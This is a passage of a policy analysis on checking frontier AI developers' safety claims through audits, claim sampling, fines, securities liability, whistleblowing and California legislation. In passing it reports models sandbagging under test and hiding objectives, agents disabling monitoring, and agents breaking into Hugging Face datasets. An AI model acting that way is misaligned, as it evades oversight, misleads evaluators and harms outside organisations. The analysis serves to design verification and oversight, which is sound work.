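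*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some presumably didn't use such software, and others may have used it but decided that their recruiters still made the real decisions, in which case the law wouldn't apply to them. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is complying or breaking the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

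An employer also has a reason to read the law narrowly. If it posts an audit showing that its software favors men, a rejected woman could use the audit in a discrimination suit. If it decides that the law doesn't apply, it has nothing to post and faces little risk of anyone finding out.

The city's consumer and worker protection department was supposed to enforce the law, but it relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the first two years. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

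The small number of complaints isn't reassuring, because applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice the employer is supposed to give them. Applicants who don't get the notice probably won't know that a program rejected them, so they have no reason to call the hotline.

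## Whether measurement, spot checks and auditors carry over to frontier AI

The public knows as little about a developer's safety tests as New York's job applicants know about hiring software, so somebody has to check what developers declare. Methods from other fields will work for some kinds of claim and fail for others.

### Facts, judgments and promises

Safety frameworks and system cards contain facts, judgments and promises. The examples below are invented.

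| Claim | Kind | Closest relative in other fields | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On March 3 the model answered 41% of 200 biology questions correctly." | Fact | An emission reading | Read the logs or run the test again |
| "Three outside biologists tested the model for two weeks." | Fact | A doctor's statement about who paid him | Ask the biologists |
| "The model would give an amateur little help with a biological weapon." | Judgment | A risk warning in an annual report | Have a second expert review the evidence |
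| "The remaining risk is acceptable." | Judgment | A manager's view that a weakness isn't material | Ask what level of risk would have been unacceptable |
| "We will repeat these tests before any major upgrade." | Promise | A plant's promise to police itself | Wait for an upgrade, then look for the tests |

Test results are the most like emission readings, because a checker can rerun the biology test and compare her score with the reported one. The backcheckers in Gujarat did the same with chimney gases.

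Judgments are more like the risk narratives that companies write for investors. A developer can state them specifically or vaguely, and readers may doubt them, but no single measurement will prove them false. For example, two experts can agree that a model scored 41% on a test and disagree about whether a model with that score is dangerous.

A promise becomes checkable when it falls due, provided everyone agrees that it has. OpenAI and xAI both argued that theirs didn't apply.

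Many safety statements combine several claims. For example, "Testing showed that the model is below our threshold for biological risk" includes a test score, a comparison of that score with a threshold, and an assumption that the test would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. A checker can quickly confirm the score without learning whether the assumption is true.

Test scores are in one respect easier to check than emissions. Gas that has left a chimney can't be measured again, but a developer can keep a copy of the model it tested, and a checker can repeat the test on that copy months later. The checker also needs the original instructions and settings, because a model may score much higher if it can search the web or try each question ten times.

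Even then, a developer and a checker who both report honestly will get different scores. Suppose each uses 200 questions drawn from the same large pool, and the model can answer about half of the pool. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8 or 9 points. New questions are still worth using because they show whether the model had memorized the old ones.

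### What doesn't carry over

Frontier AI has very few developers. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies, while more than 21,000 facilities report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Having so few developers makes inspections cheaper, and a regulator can afford to visit every one every year. But it also makes it harder to tell whether the regime works. The Gujarat researchers could compare two groups of more than 200 plants each. Comparing six AI developers with six others would show very little, because one unusual company could produce the whole result. Regulators can partly get around this by randomizing within companies, for example by choosing at random which model releases get extra checks.

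There is also no agreed unit of risk for frontier AI. Pounds of benzene are a poor measure of harm, but everyone agrees on what a pound is. Two developers' biology scores may come from different tests, and neither score converts into a probability of an attack. Regulators could make the scores comparable by paying for a common test. Money can't yet solve the problem of converting scores into risk, because that requires knowing how often people with a given amount of AI help succeed in causing a catastrophe, and there are almost no cases to learn from.

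AI systems change faster than factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may loosen a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users to a different version, even if the model itself stays the same. If a developer makes such a change every two weeks, an annual audit that examines one version misses the other 25 that year.

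The difference is in how much auditing costs. Software can compare the system in use with the one the auditor examined and raise an alarm when they differ. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. They also suggest a review after each new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

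The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, for instance by deliberately scoring below its real ability (sandbagging). Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test, but the company knew because its engineers had written the software responsible. A model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. The developer would then report a misleading score in good faith, and a fine for lying wouldn't help. Repeating the test wouldn't help either, since the checker would get the same score.

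That makes it a difference in kind, at least until researchers can reliably detect such behavior. The closest equivalent to measuring Volkswagen's exhaust on the road is studying records of the model's behavior in ordinary use. These records could reveal common problems, such as lying to customers. They would be much less useful for assessing weapons risks, because a million ordinary conversations may not include one serious attempt to build a weapon. Auditors can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging, but this requires much more access than developers usually give outsiders.

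### Sampling claims instead of companies

With so few developers, a regulator can draw claims at random instead of companies. Suppose a system card contains 100 checkable claims, 10 of them false, and an inspector picks 20 at random. The chance that the first is true is 90/100. If it is, 89 of the remaining 99 are true, so the chance that the second is also true is 89/99, and so on down to 71/81 for the twentieth. Therefore

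P(at least one false claim in the sample) = 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 71/81) ≈ 1 − 0.095 = 0.905

If the inspector checks only a fifth of the card, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false claim. The table shows how this chance varies.

| False claims among the 100 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 93% |
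| 10 | 67% | 90% | Over 99% |

Sampling works well against a developer that is careless or misleading throughout, but badly against one that makes 100 claims and lies only about the result that would have delayed the release. The inspector should therefore check all of the few claims that decide whether a model can be released, and a random sample of the rest. If 8 of the 100 claims are decisive, she can check those 8 and 12 of the other 92. If there is a single false claim, she is then certain to check it if it is decisive, and has a 13% chance of checking it otherwise.

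Repeated checks also raise the chance of sampling a false claim. If a developer publishes four system cards a year, each with 100 claims of which one is false, an inspector who samples 20 claims at random from each card has a 59% chance of picking at least one false claim over the year (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59).

These figures assume that she recognizes every false claim she checks. If she recognizes only half of them, her chance of catching the developer with 10 false claims falls from 90% to about 66%. A clean result also doesn't rule out a substantial number of false claims. If 12 of the 100 claims were false, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

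Checking a sample of published claims can't reveal a test that the developer ran but didn't report. The inspector could pick 20 test runs at random from the developer's computer logs and see whether their results appear in the system card. But the developer keeps those logs, so they are a weaker second record than a drug company's list of the doctors it paid. She could compare the logs with records of how much computing power the company used, which would make a large project harder to hide but might not expose a small one.

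Judgments shouldn't go into this draw, because the inspector can't mark them true or false. She can still ask for the evidence behind a judgment and check a random sample of the facts in it.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What it should catch | What it can miss |
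|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
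| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for sandbagging, read internal records and interview staff. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. An AAL-2 audit is close to the sampling of claims described above, and it would have been the natural way to find out whether Google ran its extra evaluations of Deep Think before launch.

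The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. It predicted that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year, and that the two highest levels might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

Until then, an audit can catch a careless developer but not one determined to lie, because an AI auditor working below AAL-3 depends on the developer to say which models exist. The backchecks in Gujarat, by contrast, didn't depend on anything the auditors said.

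An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have many systems, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean audit of the public chatbot reveals little about the others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an auditor who had examined only released products wouldn't have seen the problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses its computers and who makes its safety decisions.

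The paper's claims about what each level catches are informed guesses. Some of its contributors come from organizations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became compulsory. The paper's case for auditing may still be right, but regulators could get more convincing evidence than these guesses by planting errors in a set of records and counting how many the auditors find.

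### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Evidence from other fields suggests judging an audit law first by whether it stops companies from picking and paying their own auditors. Most current arrangements let companies do both.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
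| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, from auditors the state oversees | Usually the company | No |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No; the companies made a voluntary pledge |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | The developer | Possibly the government or a shared fund | Yes, if a legislature adopted it |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-3 | Not settled | Someone other than the developer | No; the paper only makes recommendations |

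The Illinois bill gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which compares the bill with California's existing law. In a report signed by the lead auditor, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The Attorney General can read the full report, while the public gets a summary from the developer.

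But the developer hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, and the small number of developers makes it worse. An accounting firm with 200 clients can afford to lose one, while an AI auditor with four clients of similar size would lose a quarter of its income. Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI. Trade groups that opposed AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

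California considered a similar audit first, in an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Legislators dropped this requirement before the bill passed. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that build up the auditing profession instead (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, and SB 813 sets up a process for writing the standards they apply.

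As SB 813 stood in July, a commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for companies that want to show they do better. It would also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. Neither law by itself requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

Registration gives auditors something to lose, which raises *F* in the deterrence formula. It doesn't change *g*, because a strict auditor can still lose the client. Gujarat's auditors also had licenses to lose, but that didn't keep them honest. California's registry could still provide a list of qualified auditors from which the state could later assign one at random.

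The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to adopt internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls are effective (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

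In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, so they will choose their auditors before those standards are due. The standards will also be their own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord could still produce useful practice, since auditors need clients to gain experience, but a favorable report under it should carry little weight outside the company.

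In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer for money. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were justified, and would be largely free to criticize the company in public. This would help, but if developers still choose among the evaluators, a strict evaluator may get no work even under the new funding.

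Cost is a small obstacle to audits and spot checks. Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million audit and the regulator has a fifth of the work repeated at the same rate. The total is $12 million, or $1.2 million per developer. That is 0.24% of $500 million, the revenue level at which the strictest state duties begin.

Finding auditors will be harder, because they need to understand the models, and many people who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body modeled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. More money can fix this shortage too, but it will take several years. A regulator could start by assigning each developer an auditor for two or three years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex clients.

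### Who writes the standard

A weak standard limits what an independent audit can achieve. Jensen Farms scored 96% on its audit partly because the auditor's checklist gave little weight to washing melons without disinfectant. Under SB 53, the developer writes much of the standard it would be audited against, so an auditor could certify that the developer had followed its framework even if the framework committed it to very little.

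In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended that the state be able to order a dangerous model's shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

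The case for a state standard is that companies would face the same test, and none could make its audit easier by promising less. When developers write their own rules, the one that sets a clear limit is the easiest to embarrass, as happened with xAI. A common limit removes the advantage of being vague, and a developer no longer has to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors that have set weaker limits.

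*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. Developers have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. Because AI changes so fast, governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring disclosure first gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later.

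This argument depends on verification, but California doesn't routinely check what developers publish, so it has mostly relied on trust. Singer and colleagues recognize that SB 53 is a first step and that the state needs stronger means of assessing developers. They and California's advisers want outside checks, and differ mainly on how soon the state should decide what counts as safe enough.

Business groups object to who would set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for every use of AI, from hospitals to power grids. It prefers established standards organizations, where thousands of experts work toward consensus over many years. The criticism is fair for a small commission, but the Assembly committee suggested having specialist working groups draft the standards. And if a standard took several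 years to write, developers would have long since replaced the models it described.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued for leaving standards more open. In 2025, before he joined the company, he proposed that government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

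Such a system lets several bodies try different standards at once and revise them without waiting for a legislature. If one body's tests turn out to be useless, only its members will have relied on them. The danger, as in Gujarat, is that developers will choose lenient certifiers. Government could revoke the licenses of lax certifiers, but it would have to check some of their work to find out which were lax.

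Much of this dispute concerns judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator doesn't have to settle it before standardizing which facts developers report. It could require every developer to list all the safety tests it ran on a model, including those with bad results, and to give the date, the version, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use for each test. An auditor could check most of this by sampling. Developers could keep setting their own limits for a while, as long as they define each limit as a score on a specific test.

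After a year or two, the regulator would have comparable results from every developer and could see which limits were too loose to ever stop a release. It could then set a minimum with some idea of its effect. If it sets one now, it will have to rely heavily on tests the developers designed, with no good way to tell how often those tests miss something.

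## Whether liability and reputation carry over to frontier AI

An auditor can show that a developer broke its own safety rules, but the developer will keep breaking them if it loses nothing by doing so. Under the deterrence condition, a developer must lose at least as much on average from breaking a rule as it gains. An AI developer usually gains time, because skipping a test or a safeguard can let it release its model sooner.

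### The price of a week's delay

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion. A quarter has 13 weeks, so

$16.8 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $1.29 billion a week

Delaying a new model by a week would cost Anthropic less than this, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. It would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Outsiders don't know how much that is, so the table below uses several assumed amounts.

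California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its sales in the previous financial year. Anthropic is growing so fast that the choice of year makes a big difference. At the third-quarter rate, its yearly sales would be $67.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $2.0 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* puts the company's annualized revenue at $4 billion in July 2025 and over $9 billion by January 2026. Its 2025 sales were therefore almost certainly below $9 billion, which would put the maximum fine based on that year below $270 million.

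The last three columns give the chance of receiving the maximum fine that would cancel the gain from releasing a week early.

| Revenue the new model adds | Cost of a week's delay | SB 53: $1 million | EU, on 2025 sales: $270 million at most | EU, at the latest sales rate: $2.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.65 million | 65% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1% | $13 million | No chance is enough | 5% | 0.6% |
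| 5% | $65 million | No chance is enough | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | $258 million | No chance is enough | 96% | 13% |

A single $1 million fine, even if it is certain, can't deter a company this size from releasing a new model a week early once the model adds more than about 0.08% to revenue. The EU fine is a much more serious threat, because it equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size with steady sales.

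These figures overstate the gain somewhat. Part of the extra revenue would pay for computing power, and some customers would buy a week later. But a customer who switches to a rival during that week may never come back. California could allege many violations at once, but to match the $65 million in the third row, it would have to allege 65 and be certain of proving them all.

### What the fine leaves out

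Other laws can cost a developer far more than SB 53. Legislators dropped the liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues) confirms that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. It adds that a developer's published framework may still fall under general California laws, such as the one against false advertising.

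California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on laws of this kind. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, the total would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

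Making a company give up its profits deters it little unless it is very likely to be caught. Suppose a developer gains $65 million by releasing early and, if the state catches it, has to return the $65 million and pay a $1 million fine. Getting caught leaves it only $1 million worse off than if it had not released early, so releasing early is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 98%. A court order may be a stronger deterrent. If a judge stops a developer from running certain tests until it has better safeguards, the developer suffers the delay it was trying to avoid.

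Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A personal claim may worry an executive in a way that a fine on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars does not.

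### Promising less

Raising the SB 53 fine would give developers a reason to promise less, as long as they write their own frameworks. Suppose a developer could win contracts worth $2 million by promising that outside experts will test every model for four weeks before release. There is a 10% chance that it will break the promise, perhaps because a rival releases something first, and a 50% chance that the state will then catch it.

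With a $1 million fine, the promise costs 10% × 50% × $1 million, or $50,000 on average, so the developer makes it and can afford to break it. With a $100 million fine, the promise costs $5 million on average, so the developer will instead make a vague promise that experts will test models "where appropriate". It may still run the same tests, but nobody can hold it to them.

A promise can also become too expensive for a developer to keep, even without a fine. When Anthropic first committed to pausing in 2023, it was worth about $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By the time it dropped the commitment in February 2026, a pause would have cost it far more. The company replaced the commitment with published goals that it grades itself against. The new policy isn't weaker in every respect, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version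 3.0* (2026) also has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports.

There is a good case for letting developers revise their frameworks. A developer that discovers a flaw in a test should replace it at once, and a law that treated every change as a retreat would discourage this. Singer and colleagues defend flexible frameworks because AI changes so quickly, though they leave open how much detail California should require. The state could keep most of this flexibility while making it harder for developers to back out of their promises.

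| Fix | What it prevents | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content, such as a named test and a limit for each severe risk | Leaving a risk out, or describing it too vaguely to check | Choose an easy test or a generous limit |
| Notice before a change takes effect | Loosening a limit just before a model would exceed it | Loosen the limit well in advance |
| Published reasons for each change | Weakening a promise without anyone noticing | Give a bad reason |

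SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for changing a framework, but allows them up to 30 days after the change to do so. A developer could learn on June 1 that its new model exceeds a limit, raise the limit on June 2, release the model on June 3 and explain the change at the end of the month. If the law required 60 days' notice, the model would have to meet the old limit until August. Changes that make a framework stricter wouldn't need notice.

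Requiring minimum content seems the most valuable of these fixes. A developer that has to name a test and a limit can't respond to a higher fine by writing "where appropriate" instead. Legislators could then raise the fine with less risk that developers would remove specific commitments from their frameworks.

### Who might punish a developer

In other fields, disclosure often worked because companies expected somebody to respond. AI developers' safety disclosures have several possible audiences, but so far most have reacted little.

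**Investors.** In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On November 17, the company expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The next day it sold 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading then opened 34% higher, at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

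The warnings didn't deter investors. But investors may have taken the risks into account long before, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Shareholders who worry about safety also have little power to change the company's policy, because a company owned by the founders controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

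Business customers seem to have cared more about how well the models worked than about the Hugging Face attack. If they had punished OpenAI heavily for it, its rivals should have gained, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, mainly because customers preferred those companies' models. This evidence is weak because Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own model that summer.

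One very large customer, the federal government, did react to a developer's safety policy, but it used the threat of lost business against a restriction on dangerous uses. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Losing government business can therefore hurt a developer much more than a $1 million fine.

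An insurer could refuse to cover a developer with poor safeguards or charge it more. But Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that excludes catastrophes has little reason to check whether a developer can prevent them. Insurers may be more useful for smaller incidents that they would have to pay for, such as break-ins at other companies.

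Developers have reason to listen to skilled researchers, who are hard to replace. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government in July 2026 for a way to slow the AI race. They may have appealed to the government because few of them think one company will slow down alone. One signatory, who works at Google DeepMind, doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

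**The press and public officials.** Press reports helped make the Hugging Face attack a legislative issue, and Attorney General Bonta sued four months after the attack. This is the clearest case so far of a disclosure leading to a serious threat against a developer, but the disclosure concerned an incident rather than the contents of a safety framework.

The lawsuit may also lead developers to disclose less. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Similarly, American companies that admitted weak accounting controls were more likely to face lawsuits than companies that had kept quiet.

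But OpenAI's secrecy is also part of the case against it. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have known about at most a third of the incidents.

### Safety statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the SEC. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if this document contains an important false statement or leaves out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

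Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had described a safeguard that didn't exist, and the shares fell from $83 to $60 when investors found out. At $23 a share, the loss on 980 million shares would be about $22.5 billion. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for any part of the fall that had other causes, and some buyers would struggle to show that they had bought their shares in the offering. But even 1% of that loss is 225 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The 1995 law that protects companies from suits over forecasts wouldn't apply, because it excludes initial public offerings.

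A separate rule against securities fraud covers what a company says elsewhere. Investors who rely on a false statement in a safety framework or system card can sue, even if the safety team wrote the document for researchers. They have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Before the prospectus appeared, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had no comfortable way to describe its risks. A candid description would give plaintiffs' lawyers an admission that its product might be catastrophically dangerous, but if the company played the risks down, one of its own senior alignment researchers would be on record contradicting it.

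The company made some quite specific admissions. Nolan reports that it told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". But Mowshowitz found that the filing was mostly boilerplate, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down the danger.

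Securities law has two limits for policing safety claims. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general statements, such as a "commitment to AI safety", because no sensible investor would rely on them, so this law also rewards vagueness. It also protects people who lose money on shares, not people harmed by an AI system. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. A developer can fully disclose a danger to its investors, do nothing about it, and be safer from their lawsuits than if it had not disclosed it.

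### Early reporting and insiders

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Missing the deadline can lead to a fine, but reporting early doesn't reduce any other penalty. The developer's main reward for reporting is that the public can't request the reports. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. This might reward a cooperative company, but it doesn't reduce the fine specifically for reporting an incident.

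Without a discount for prompt reporting, hiding an incident can cost a developer less than reporting it. Suppose an incident would lead to $50 million in lawsuit costs if it became known, and failing to report it would add a $1 million fine. A developer that reports it pays $50 million, assuming the report leads to the lawsuits. One that hides it pays $51 million if the state finds out and nothing otherwise, so hiding it is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 98%. If prompt reporting halved the lawsuit costs, reporting would be cheaper whenever that chance was above 49%.

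A state can't promise to halve private lawsuits, but it can reduce its own penalties, on conditions like those EPA set for polluters.

Employees are the other likely source of reports. Kumayama and colleagues explain that SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. Staff who allege retaliation can seek a court order and their lawyers' fees, and the company then has to prove its case. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on what has happened since.

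These protections don't cover outside contractors, or a product engineer who comes across a faked test result, because risk assessment isn't her job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. Restricting protection to the safety team makes little sense, since people outside it can also discover that a published claim is false.

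SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward either, and a share of its fines wouldn't be worth much to a well-paid engineer. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, but if she owns $5 million of the company's shares and her report lowers their price by 10%, she loses $500,000. She might do better under the SEC's reward program, which draws on larger penalties and doesn't depend on her job title, but she would have to show that the false safety claim broke securities law.

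### Moves to change the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

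OpenAI's change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents got into five customer datasets. It would probably leave out cases in which agents disable monitoring inside the developer's own systems, though these may be an early warning of something worse. A broader rule could require a confidential report whenever a developer loses control of an agent, and a public report only when the incident affects someone else.

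Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter, given its behavior at the time. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained more broadly about the industry, parts of which had recently been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

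Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a different objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argues that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. His objection is weaker while SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, but it would matter more if legislators extended the monitoring duty to all developers.

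The request came only ten days before the legislative session ended. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have adopted his earlier, stricter bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

On December 7, the first day of the new session, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker announced a much more ambitious bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers. Each month they would have to publish how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The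 bill would also cap the share of computing power that goes to AI systems building more capable successors, and make developers wait before using a new model to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Becker's reason for the legislation is that humans should control AI, not the other way around. Bonta said California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and that he didn't expect Congress to act soon. A supporter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

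Monthly verified figures would be a big improvement on a framework that nobody routinely checks. But only the total amount of computing power is easy to verify, not how it is divided. Suppose a developer spends 10% of it on work that is clearly about safety, 70% on work that clearly isn't, and 20% on training models to follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. The developer could report a safety share of 10% or 30% without making up any numbers. The evaluators will need a definition of safety work that the developers didn't write. Somebody will also have to pay the evaluators, and Becker said the cost of evaluation was still being worked out.
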